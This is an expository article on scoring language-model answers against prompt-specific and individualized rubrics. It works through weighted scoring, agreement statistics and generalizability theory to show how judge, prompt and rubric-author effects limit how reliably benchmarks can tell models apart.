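# Measuring whether AI models meet individual criteria when every prompt has its own rubric

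## Rubrics written for one prompt and one person

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a judge scores a piece of work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that the practice comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to turn an unspoken sense of quality into standards that another marker could apply. Researchers who evaluate language models adopted rubrics because much of what people ask a model for, such as advice about a rash or an explanation of a loan, has no answer key, and two good answers may hardly share a sentence. A rubric replaces "is this a good answer?" with a series of smaller questions, which the judge, a person or another language model, answers one at a time. In the finest-grained form, which Chen and colleagues call atomic, each criterion is a single statement that the judge marks as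 met or not met.

Many evaluations now use a different rubric for every prompt, and some write the rubric for one particular person. An invented case shows why anyone would bother. Nora and Victor each type the same question into a chatbot: "I owe $300,000 on a 30-year mortgage at 5%. What does a one-point rise in the rate mean for me?" Nora wants plain words, fewer than 150 of them, and one worked figure. Victor is an accountant and wants the formula and a table. The arithmetic is the same for both. For a loan P, a monthly rate r and n monthly payments, the payment is Pr / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). That comes to $1,610.46 at 5% and $1,798.65 at 6%, a rise of about $188 a month. Their rubrics might look like this:

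| Rubric | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | The answer states that the payment rises by about $188 a month | +8 |
| Nora | The answer uses everyday words and explains any financial term | +5 |
| Nora | The answer has fewer than 150 words | +4 |
| Nora | The answer works through exactly one figure | +3 |
| Nora | The answer contains a formula or a table | −5 |
| Victor | The answer states that the payment rises by about $188 a month | +8 |
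| Victor | The answer gives the payment formula and defines its symbols | +6 |
| Victor | The answer has a table of payments at three or more rates | +6 |
| Victor | The answer explains what an interest rate is | −2 |

Victor's and Nora's rubrics share only the first criterion. Including the formula and the table adds twelve points under Victor's rubric and subtracts five under Nora's, so no answer can get full marks under both.

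### Three kinds of rubric

The oldest approach is to use one rubric for all prompts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) does this in CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations built to test the paper's scoring software. The same six criteria, including factual accuracy, helpfulness and response length, apply to every conversation. On the mortgage question, a rubric like that would reward a correct and helpful answer, so Nora's ideal answer and Victor's could both score well.

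A prompt-specific rubric is written for a single prompt. For the mortgage question, a banker might require the answer to include the $188 and a warning that a fixed-rate borrower pays nothing extra until the fixed term ends. These criteria would make no sense for any other prompt, but they would apply to both Nora and Victor.

A rubric for one person and one prompt contains individualized criteria, which state what that person wants from the answer. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) give each pairing of a person and a problem its own list of attributes, such as empathy or technical jargon, each with a preferred value and a weight. The weights add up to 1, and a judge grades each attribute on a short numerical scale rather than as met or not met. In their medical example, one patient wants reassurance and plain language while another wants the terminology. They make the list specific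 to the problem as well as the person because someone who wants precise jargon while studying for an exam may want none in an emergency of their own. The people in PrefDisco are synthetic, and a language model generated them from personality inventories.

Other benchmarks use data from real people. PDR-Bench, the test set of *Towards Personalized Deep Research* (2025), matches 50 research tasks with 25 authentic user profiles to make 250 pairs, an average of five profiles per task. LaMP-QA uses questions that people posted along with a longer explanation of what they wanted. According to *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026), the key aspects of that explanation become the rubric.

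In practice, some rubrics mix criteria written for one prompt with criteria shared across prompts. *HelpBench* (2026) has a factual rubric for each of its 450 questions about privacy, safety and security, and adds the same criteria on tone and simplicity to all of them. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases, about 42% of the criteria occur in only one case, and the rest recur. A score from such a rubric therefore partly measures general qualities, such as tone, that aren't specific to the prompt.

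There is some evidence that specific criteria help judges tell good answers from bad ones better than general criteria do. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had language models choose between a good and a bad answer to medical prompts using five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many prompts, or the prompt's own rubric. The models chose best with the prompt's own rubric. With the coarser criteria, they often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced ties. However, the design favored this result because the good answers came from physicians and the bad ones came from a model instructed to follow rubrics from other prompts.

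### HealthBench and PRBench

The criteria in that experiment came from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 and which later work has copied widely. It has 5,000 conversations about health, most of them synthetic, between a model and a layperson or health professional. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or just under ten per conversation. Several physicians also validated a common list of 34 criteria on critical behaviour, such as referring emergencies to hospital, and 3,671 of the conversations also have criteria from this list.

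Each HealthBench criterion is worth a nonzero whole number of points from −10 to +10. A negative criterion describes something the answer should not do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the judge marks such a criterion as met when the undesirable behaviour is present, and the answer loses the points. Each conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has.

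*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to finance and law. The team recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 finance prompts and 500 legal ones, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, for a total of 19,356 criteria. The weights again run from −10 to +10 without zero, but the professionals first had to choose one of six levels of severity and then a number within it. A weight of +8 to +10 marks a criterion the answer must meet to succeed, +4 to +7 one that materially improves the answer, and +1 to +3 a nicety. The negative levels mirror these, with the lowest covering errors that make the answer invalid or harmful. One finance prompt asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum after a shock to government bond spreads. Its rubric gives 10 points for correctly defining the ratio and 7 for advising the use of prearranged secured borrowing.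 A negative criterion elsewhere in the dataset deducts points for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

The expert who wrote a PRBench prompt also wrote its rubric, and a second expert reviewed both. This is a sensible way to get good rubrics, but it means that a low score on one prompt might come from a hard question or a demanding author, and nobody can tell which from the data.

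### From verdicts to a score

When all weights are positive, the usual score is

score = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The score is the share of available points that the answer earned. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, use this form for clinical notes, except that their judge may also give part marks.

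HealthBench and PRBench divide the points an answer earns by the sum of the positive weights, so negative weights count only in the numerator. If the denominator included negative weights, a score could exceed 1. Nora's five weights add up to 15, but a perfect answer earns 20 points, which would give a score of 20/15, or 1.33.

Suppose a model sends Nora 170 words in everyday language. The answer explains what an interest rate is and gives the $188 as its one worked figure, without formula or table. It meets three of her four positive criteria and misses the word limit:

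(8 + 5 + 0 + 3) / 20 = 0.80

Under Victor's rubric, the same 170-word response earns 8 points for the figure and loses 2 for the explanation he did not need, so it scores 6/20, or 0.30.

A score can now fall below zero. An answer to Nora that runs to 400 words of jargon, with a formula, several sums and the wrong monthly figure, gets −5/20, or −0.25. Evaluators handle negative scores differently. Akyürek and colleagues average over all prompts and raise the result to zero only if the average is negative, so a negative score on one prompt offsets points earned on others. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, sets each negative score to zero before averaging. If the two answers to Nora were the whole benchmark, the same verdicts would give (0.80 − 0.25)/2 = 0.275 under the first rule and (0.80 + 0)/2 = 0.40 under the second.

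The score also depends on how the criteria are worded. If Nora's last criterion read "contains no formula or table" and carried +5, the 170-word answer would earn 21 points out of 25 and score 0.84, though neither the answer nor her wishes had changed. To deal with this, Akyürek and colleagues offer a second score, which subtracts the lowest possible total from the numerator and the denominator so that every prompt's score runs from 0 to 1. For the original wording, that gives (16 + 5)/(20 + 5), which is also 0.84. They use the second score to compare categories of criteria, where some prompts have only negative ones, and keep the first formula for the headline results.

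A weighted share also doesn't show how often an answer meets every criterion. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone for one fictional user, and scored the required operations separately from the choices that depended on the user. The best agent met 91.6% of the criteria for required operations, such as booking a table, and 69.4% of those for the user's choices, such as booking the right restaurant at the right time. It met every criterion in only 47.7% of the tasks.

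### Whether a score repeats and whether it is the right score

Reliability is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is how well the score measures what it is supposed to measure, which for individualized criteria is what the person wants. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Scores can be very reliable across repeated runs but much less so across rubric writers, so a claim of reliability is incomplete without a description of what varied between measurements. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that sells the system they tested, had a language model score the same clinical notes twice against the same rubrics. The median difference between the two runs was zero. Each case also had a second rubric written by another clinician, and the two rubrics produced only moderately similar rankings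 of the case's ten notes. In the later rounds of the study, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.38 and 0.43.

Validity can fail even when every verdict is correct. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks how to test for carbon dioxide, with a one-line rubric that gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, and so does one that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, so even a careful judge could not separate them with that rubric.

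The gap can be wider for personal wishes. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that adapts its reports to the reader. It did well with simulated users and language-model judges. They then interviewed 21 real users, who were mostly satisfied but reported nine kinds of error the judges had missed, such as profiles that overstated the user's expertise.

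Studies of reliability mostly report one of three statistics. Percent agreement is the share of verdicts on which two judges agree. It is easy to read and flatters judges who nearly always say the same thing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

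Suppose two judges each mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, and agree on 90 of the 100. By chance alone, they would both say "met" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "not met" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is so low because the judges agree on 85 criteria as met but only 5 as not met, which means the second judge confirms just five of the ten failures the first judge finds. If each judge had marked only half the criteria as met, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

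Published figures show the same effect. Two language-model judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three models classified criteria as factual, procedural or normative. Their agreement was slightly higher, at 80%, but they put most criteria in a single class, so chance agreement was 65% and kappa (in a version for more than two judges) was only about 0.43.

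The intraclass correlation does a similar job for numerical scores. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance)

What counts as error depends on how the scores will be used. Suppose one judge gives three answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The second judge is harsher by 0.1 each time, but the ranking and the gaps between answers are the same. If only the comparison between answers matters, this harshness isn't an error and the intraclass correlation is 1. The correlation drops to 0.89 if the harshness counts as error, as it should when the scores themselves matter, for example because an answer needs 0.5 to pass.

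All three statistics usually describe judges, but scores also depend on other things. The 0.80 for Nora's answer would have been 0.30 with Victor's rubric, and 0.84 with a change of wording. A different prompt, a different rubric author or a second attempt by the same model might also have changed it. Generalizability theory is a statistical theory that treats these influences together, splitting the variation in scores into its sources. It can be used to examine how much of a score of 0.8 is due to the model itself.

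## Splitting the variation in scores into its sources

Psychologists and educators traditionally treated a test score as the sum of a true value and an error. A single error term does not separate the effect of a lucky draw of questions from that of a generous marker. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, measures each source of error separately as a variance, the average squared distance from a mean. Researchers can then see which source adds the most error and what would reduce it.

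### A science test with five tasks

*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) explains the method with a science test that California ran in 1989–90. Students rotated through five stations, with a task at each. At one they tested rocks to identify an unknown sample, and at another they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters scored every student's written work on all five tasks, from 0 to 4.

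The object of measurement is what the test is meant to tell apart, here the students. The tasks and raters are facets, which are conditions of measurement that could have been different. Students, tasks and raters are all crossed, because every student did every task and every rater scored all the work. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, by the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives an example of nesting in which a team of raters assessed teachers on tasks unique to each teacher. Tasks were nested in teachers, so a low score could come from weak teaching or hard tasks.

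Because the California design was crossed, Brennan could list seven separate variance components for a single rating:

| Source | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.298 | Some students are better at science overall |
| Tasks | 0.092 | Some tasks are harder |
| Raters | 0.003 | Some raters are harsher |
| Student by task | 0.493 | Different students do well on different tasks |
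| Student by rater | 0.000 | Raters favor different students |
| Task by rater | 0.002 | Raters are harsh on different tasks |
| Residual | 0.148 | The three-way interaction and everything else |

The student-by-task interaction accounts for nearly half of the total variation in scores. The student who did best on the rocks task was often not the one who did best on the lake water task, so a score on one task is a poor measure of a student's general ability.

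Averaging over several tasks and raters reduces these errors. Each component that disturbs the comparison between students is divided by the number of conditions it depends on. With five tasks and three raters, the error is

0.493/5 + 0.000/3 + 0.148/15 = 0.108

The generalizability coefficient is the variance between students divided by that variance plus the error:

0.298 / (0.298 + 0.108) = 0.73

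With ten tasks and one rater, the error falls to 0.493/10 + 0.148/10 = 0.064 and the coefficient rises to 0.82. The longer test is more reliable even though it uses ten ratings per student instead of fifteen. Extra raters hardly help because the raters already ranked the students in the same order, which Brennan attributes to clear scoring rubrics and good training. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise the single-task coefficient to just 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.493), or 0.38.

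Agreement between raters can hide this problem. If two raters score the same task, the correlation between their scores is roughly

(0.298 + 0.493) / (0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148) = 0.84

Both raters see the same student doing the same task, so the student-by-task component is now in the numerator. Brennan warns that the usual figures for agreement between raters are almost always too high for this reason. As a measure of general ability in science, a single rating of that task has a coefficient of just 0.32.

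### Estimating and planning

A generalizability (G) study estimates the variance components, and a decision (D) study uses them to predict how well another design would work. The 0.82 for the ten-task science test is a D study result. It was projected from the five-task data, and no students took the ten-task test.

A crossed G study allows the widest range of projections. If each task had its own raters, the data would mix the student-by-rater component with the residual, so nobody could predict the effect of having the same raters score every task.

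The coefficient also depends on how broadly the conclusion is meant to apply. A facet is random if its levels stand for a larger set, as when five tasks stand for all the science tasks that might have been used. It is fixed if the conclusion concerns only those levels. Brennan's earlier article *Generalizability Theory* (1992) illustrates this with an invented writing test that has three essay questions and two raters. The same scores give a coefficient of 0.74 if the questions are random and 0.88 if they are fixed, since a student's special talent for those three questions then counts as part of what the test measures. The higher coefficient therefore applies only to conclusions about those three questions.

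### Models in place of students

To apply the theory to language models, we can replace students with models, tasks with prompts and raters with judges. If every model answers every prompt and every judge scores each answer several times, the variance of a single score is

σ²(X) = σ²m + σ²p + σ²j + σ²mp + σ²mj + σ²pj + σ²mpj + σ²e

Here σ²m is the variance between the models' averages over all prompts and judges. The components σ²p and σ²j reflect differences in prompt difficulty and judge harshness, and σ²pj reflects differences in which prompts each judge scores harshly. A large σ²mp means that different models do well on different prompts, and a large σ²mj means that different judges favor different models. The three-way component σ²mpj reflects a judge favoring a model on a particular prompt. The last component, σ²e, is the variation when a judge scores the same answer again, and it can't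 be separated from σ²mpj without repeats. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS Lab, makes the same point about a simpler design, where one trial per combination isn't enough to tell an interaction from chance.

For nₚ prompts, nⱼ judges and nₖ repeats, the relative error is

σ²δ = σ²mp/nₚ + σ²mj/nⱼ + σ²mpj/(nₚnⱼ) + σ²e/(nₚnⱼnₖ)

and the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²δ)

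The error omits σ²p, σ²j and σ²pj because the effects they measure shift every model's score equally, without changing the gaps between models.

A judge that favors particular models changes the gaps between models' scores. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, and then judge all the answers from 1 to 10. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen itself both averaged 8.02. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Gemini averaged 8.68 and Qwen 5.99. A difference in harshness alone would have moved both scores in the same direction, but Gemini's was higher under Claude and Qwen's was much lower. Four of the five models came first, or tied for first, under at least one judge.

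Absolute error matters when there is a pass mark, or when someone compares scores from two studies that used different prompts or judges. The difficulty of the prompts and the harshness of the judges no longer cancel, so the error becomes

σ²Δ = σ²δ + σ²p/nₚ + σ²j/nⱼ + σ²pj/(nₚnⱼ)

Using σ²Δ in place of σ²δ gives the dependability coefficient, which can't be higher than the generalizability coefficient. The difference between the two is small for the California test, where the dependability coefficient is 0.70 with five tasks and three raters and 0.80 with ten tasks and one rater. It can be much larger with language-model judges. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average MT-Bench score when a single judge scored one answer per question. That figure includes differences in how harshly judges score overall, which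 would cancel if the same judge scored all the models.

Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know whether a gap between two models is real. The minimum detectable difference puts the relative error into points on the scoring scale:

MDD = 1.96 √(2σ²δ)

The error variance is doubled because both models' scores contain error, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence if the errors are roughly normal. If σ²δ is 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.055, so a lead of 0.03 could easily be luck.

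Unlike the coefficient, the minimum detectable difference does not depend on σ²m. Adding a few very weak models to an evaluation increases σ²m and so raises the coefficient, but it does not help separate the top two models.

### When the answer is the object

Several applications of generalizability theory to language-model judges treat the individual answer as the object of measurement. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does this for writing in a Chinese language exam, which makes sense because each candidate needs the right mark. Comparing models instead requires knowing how reliably the scores distinguish one model from another.

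Each answer belongs to one model and one prompt, so the real variance between answers is σ²m + σ²p + σ²mp. All of it counts as signal, including the variance from prompt difficulty. If two models are equally good on every prompt, some prompts are much harder than others, and the judges agree perfectly, the coefficient for answers is 1 because the judges reliably separate good answers from bad ones, while the coefficient for models is 0 because the models don't differ.

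Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how easily such a coefficient can be misread. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten statements written for each question, a checklist much like a prompt-specific rubric. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for met-or-not-met verdicts, was 0.5223. Error-free verdicts on the same answers gave 0.5231, so the coefficient was low because of how Zhu had constructed the answers, not because of the judge's errors. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

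Studies of answers can still reveal a lot about judges. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 ratings of 120 hypothetical requests from English learners to a professor, using three language models as judges, four wordings of the instructions, and five runs of each combination. When the instructions were fixed, each judge's ratings agreed closely from run to run, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74, mainly because different judges ranked the requests differently. Averaging over all the judges and wordings raised it to 0.93. Treating the three judges as fixed raised it to 0.98, but then the scores apply only to those three judges. Because the data are artificial, these numbers illustrate the method and don't estimate how real judges behave.

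Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed real judgments of 141 answers to safety prompts. The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreement about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. An ordinary confidence interval gets narrower as the number of prompts grows but doesn't account for the choice of judge, so in Messing's simulations such intervals missed the true value more often when there were more prompts.

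### The ceiling for a single judge

The relative error has a similar consequence for comparisons between models. Suppose one judge scores all the answers, so that nⱼ = 1, and let the number of prompts grow without limit. The terms with nₚ in the denominator shrink to zero, which leaves

σ²δ → σ²mj

Eρ² → σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mj)

This is the highest coefficient that a single judge can reach. If the judge is biased towards one model, adding prompts only measures that bias more precisely. The minimum detectable difference likewise cannot fall below 1.96 √(2σ²mj).

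Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derived this ceiling and set out to measure it. The study compared 42 systems (14 models, each in three prompt configurations). Nine language models scored the answers from 0 to 5, three times each, for about 350,000 judgments in total. Three sets of prompts came from the benchmarks MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Anand selected a fourth set of prompts because systems scored very differently on them.

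At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies of earlier responses, because the service that passed requests to the judges had been storing them. Left uncorrected, this would have made σ²e look like zero and the judges look perfectly consistent.

Six of the nine judges were current models, from two companies at three levels of capability. Anand added a deliberately weak judge, an older model of the kind that published work often relied on, and a second copy of one of the six that ran through a different provider. Since few people would choose the extra three today, Anand treats the six as the main panel. The ceilings differ considerably between the two panels:

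| Prompts | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

By convention, 0.8 is an acceptable coefficient. Three of the four sets can reach it with a single judge drawn from the six, but none can with one drawn from the panel of nine. The ceiling therefore depends on both the prompts and the set of judges, and most published work does not specify which judges would have been acceptable. The estimates are also uncertain, because 42 systems are few for estimating a variance. The 95% interval for MT-Bench under the six judges runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

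A small variance component can matter a lot if adding questions doesn't reduce it, as MT-Bench illustrates. Under all nine judges, the variance between systems was 0.044 and the system-by-prompt variance was 0.286. The ceiling of 0.600 implies a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029, a tenth of the system-by-prompt variance. Averaging over the benchmark's 80 questions reduces the system-by-prompt variance to 0.0036 but leaves the system-by-judge variance at 0.029. With one judge and one run, the minimum detectable difference is therefore 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with 80, and adding more questions cannot bring it below about 0.47.

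Many published improvements are smaller than that. Anand found 17 papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench and converted their results to the same 0–5 scale. The median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54. Confidence intervals would not necessarily have made this problem clear to readers. On Anand's data, the common method of resampling the prompts gave margins of error that were too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, because it left out variation from the judge.

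Here too, the results depend on whether the object of measurement is a model or a configured system. Anand's headline figures are for systems, and on MT-Bench more than half of the variance between systems came from different configurations of the same model. When the object is the model, the nine-judge ceiling falls from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2. Showing that one model is better than another is therefore harder than showing the same for two configured systems.

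A different way of scoring can raise the ceiling. Anand's judges used a general 0–5 rubric, so Anand rescored MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instructions, a 1–10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, questions and judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, about as much as Anand gained by dropping the three extra judges. The instructions, scale and reference answers all changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

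A high coefficient doesn't mean that the ranking is right. Anand checked this on SummEval, a collection of summaries that experts had rated. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, but agreement with the experts' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. One possible reason is a bias that every judge shares, such as the preference for longer texts that Kishore built into the simulated ratings. A shared bias adds to the variance between answers, so it counts as signal in the theory.

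### Asking which answer is better

Judges can also choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Anand compared each of 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts. Four judges decided every comparison twice in each order of the two answers. After Anand removed incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 prompts remained.

The single-judge ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). The judges disagreed far less about which answer was better than about how many points an answer deserved. Some of the systems were from 2023 and easy to beat, but the ceiling stayed between 0.954 and 0.974 without them. Anand concludes that the low ceilings come from scoring answers one at a time, not from a general failing of language-model judges. Comparison with the nine-judge ceilings supports this strongly, but comparison with the best result for the six current judges, 0.929, gives weaker support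 because the pairwise experiment was small and used a different panel.

In pairwise judging, systems won an average of 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first than when the same answers came second. This advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so it doesn't simply cancel out when every system appears first. Among 53 published comparisons of win rates, the median improvement was 7.0 points, less than the average benefit of going first.

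Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias, but a win or a loss carries little information, so the minimum detectable difference remains large. With one judge, it is 19.1 points for 30 prompts and still 10.1 points for 500. A preference between two answers also doesn't show which of Nora's criteria either answer meets.

Every prompt in Anand's main study shared the same 0–5 rubric, so its ceilings don't show what happens when the rubric changes. NCME calls this "the problem of one", meaning that data with a single level of a facet cannot show how much that facet matters. Benchmarks such as HealthBench have many rubrics, but each is nested in its prompt. If a model does badly on one of those prompts, σ²mp grows by the same amount whether the model answered the question poorly or the rubric happened to penalize its style.

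## Separating the rubric's effect from the model's quality

A rubric written for the mortgage question can't score an answer about a rash. Rubrics are therefore nested in prompts, which changes the list of variance components. Suppose that several models each answer every prompt once, that every prompt has one or more rubrics, and that one judge scores each answer under all the rubrics for its prompt. With the judge held fixed, the variance of a single score is

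σ²(X) = σ²m + σ²p + σ²r:p + σ²mp + σ²mr:p + σ²e

The colon means "nested in". The component σ²p reflects how much prompts differ in difficulty, averaged over all the rubrics that could be written for each one, while σ²r:p reflects how much rubrics for the same prompt differ in harshness. The model-by-rubric interaction, σ²mr:p, reflects how much the gaps between models change when a prompt gets a different rubric. σ²m, σ²mp and σ²e mean the same as before.

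### One rubric per prompt

Most benchmarks have a single rubric for each prompt. Because the two always appear together in the data, any analysis can estimate only the sums σ²p + σ²r:p and σ²mp + σ²mr:p, not the individual variances.

Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, calls components that merge in this way "completely confounded". The problem is worse here than in a test where each task has its own raters, because the rubric's effects merge with the prompt's.

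Here is an invented case. Models A and B both average 0.70 on a benchmark, but on the mortgage question A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.30. Perhaps the question is hard, or perhaps its rubric is harsh. B may be bad at mortgages, or the rubric may reward something A happens to do, such as showing the formula. A second rubric by another author, applied to the same two answers, would help to settle both matters:

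| A and B under the second rubric | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.30 | The question is hard, and A answered it better |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | The first rubric was harsh, but A still answered better |
| 0.30 and 0.50 | The question is hard, and A's lead came from the first rubric |
| 0.60 and 0.80 | The first rubric was harsh, and A's lead came from it |

For comparing A with B, the harshness doesn't matter. A harsh rubric takes the same amount off both scores and leaves the gap alone, so σ²r:p does not appear in the relative error:

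σ²δ = σ²mp/nₚ + σ²mr:p/(nₚnᵣ) + σ²e/(nₚnᵣnₖ)

Here nᵣ is the number of rubrics per prompt and nₖ is the number of times the judge scores each answer under each rubric. The model-by-rubric interaction stays in the error because it changes the gap between the models, and in the last two rows of the table it reverses their order.

### When the error bars are right anyway

Researchers can calculate a correct margin of error for a comparison of two models, A and B, without separating the rubrics' effects from the models' quality, as long as the rubrics are independent of one another. They subtract B's score from A's on every prompt and measure how much the differences vary. That variation already includes the effect of some rubrics happening to favor A and others B, along with the variation that comes from the prompts.

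As a hypothetical example, if σ²mp is 0.010, σ²mr:p is 0.020, and we ignore the judge's inconsistency, the variance of the difference between two models on one prompt is 2 × (0.010 + 0.020) = 0.06. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is √(0.06/100), or about 0.024, and the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 times that, or 0.048. An analyst would get the same result from the raw differences without knowing that two-thirds of the variance came from the rubrics. The analyst needs to separate the components only to learn how to shrink the error, or whether a model's low score on a prompt reflects a bad answer.

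Independence fails if one author writes every rubric. An author who always includes a criterion about warnings gives cautious models an advantage on every prompt. This is the model-by-author interaction, σ²ma, and with a single author the relative error becomes

σ²δ = σ²ma + σ²mp/nₚ + σ²mr:p/(nₚnᵣ)

The first term has no denominator, so it sets a floor, just as σ²mj does when there is only one judge. Brennan's hypothetical writing test shows the same effect. Going from three essay questions to six, with the same two raters marking everything, raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.82. The classical formula for a test of double length predicts 0.85, because it wrongly halves the error from the raters' preferences as well. If each question has its own raters, their preferences average out over the questions, and three questions give a coefficient of 0.76 rather than 0.74.

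Now add σ²ma = 0.0004 to the invented components. That is a fiftieth of σ²mr:p, and it means that a change of author typically moves a model's average by about 0.02 relative to the other models. The minimum detectable differences are:

| Design | One author for all rubrics | A different author for every rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one rubric each | 0.073 | 0.048 |
| 100 prompts, two rubrics each | 0.068 | 0.039 |
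| 200 prompts, one rubric each | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| Unlimited prompts | 0.055 | 0 |

Doubling either the prompts or the rubrics per prompt requires 200 rubrics. Doubling the prompts helps more because it halves the error variance from both σ²mp and σ²mr:p, although it also requires new answers from every model. Neither change helps much if one author writes all the rubrics. The author's contribution to the error variance, 0.0004, is larger than the other two terms combined once there are more than 75 prompts, and adding prompts cannot bring the detectable difference below 0.055.

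The usual error bars would not reveal the problem, because the author's preferences push the difference between A and B in the same direction on every prompt and so don't add to the spread. With 100 prompts and one author, an analyst would still report a detectable difference of 0.048 when the true figure is 0.073. With 200 prompts, the analyst would report 0.034 instead of 0.065, so the error bars would be more misleading on the larger benchmark.

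Benchmarks written by many experts fall between these extremes. PRBench's 182 professionals each wrote about six prompts, and HealthBench has about 19 conversations per physician. An analyst can account for each author's influence by treating all of that author's prompts as one cluster, for example by resampling whole authors instead of single prompts. Shared instructions are harder to account for, because if all authors are instructed to reward a certain style, that preference will affect every rubric, however many people write them.

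### A design that separates the effects

To separate the rubric's effect from the prompt's, a study needs to have at least two rubrics for each prompt and score every answer under each of them. Different people should write the rubrics, without seeing each other's criteria or any of the answers. In PRBench, a second expert reviews and corrects the first expert's rubric, which may well improve it but still leaves only one rubric per prompt.

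To make the estimate, the analyst calculates model A's lead over model B on each prompt, once under each of the two rubrics. The prompt contributes the same amount to both leads, while the rubric's contribution changes with the rubric. With the invented components, the lead under either rubric has a variance of 0.06, and the two leads have a covariance of 2σ²mp = 0.02, so their correlation across prompts is one-third. A correlation near 1 would mean that the rubrics hardly matter, and a correlation near 0 would mean that the leads on individual prompts were almost entirely due to the rubrics. Making the same comparison with the models' average score on each prompt, instead of the lead, separates the difficulty of the prompts from the harshness of the rubrics.

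All the rubrics for a prompt must score the same answers. Otherwise, variation between a model's attempts would look like an effect of the rubric. Scoring some answers twice under the same rubric is also worthwhile, because otherwise σ²e counts towards σ²mr:p. This does not replace using new rubrics because, as Kishore explains, agreement between repeated runs only supports conclusions about the conditions that stayed fixed.

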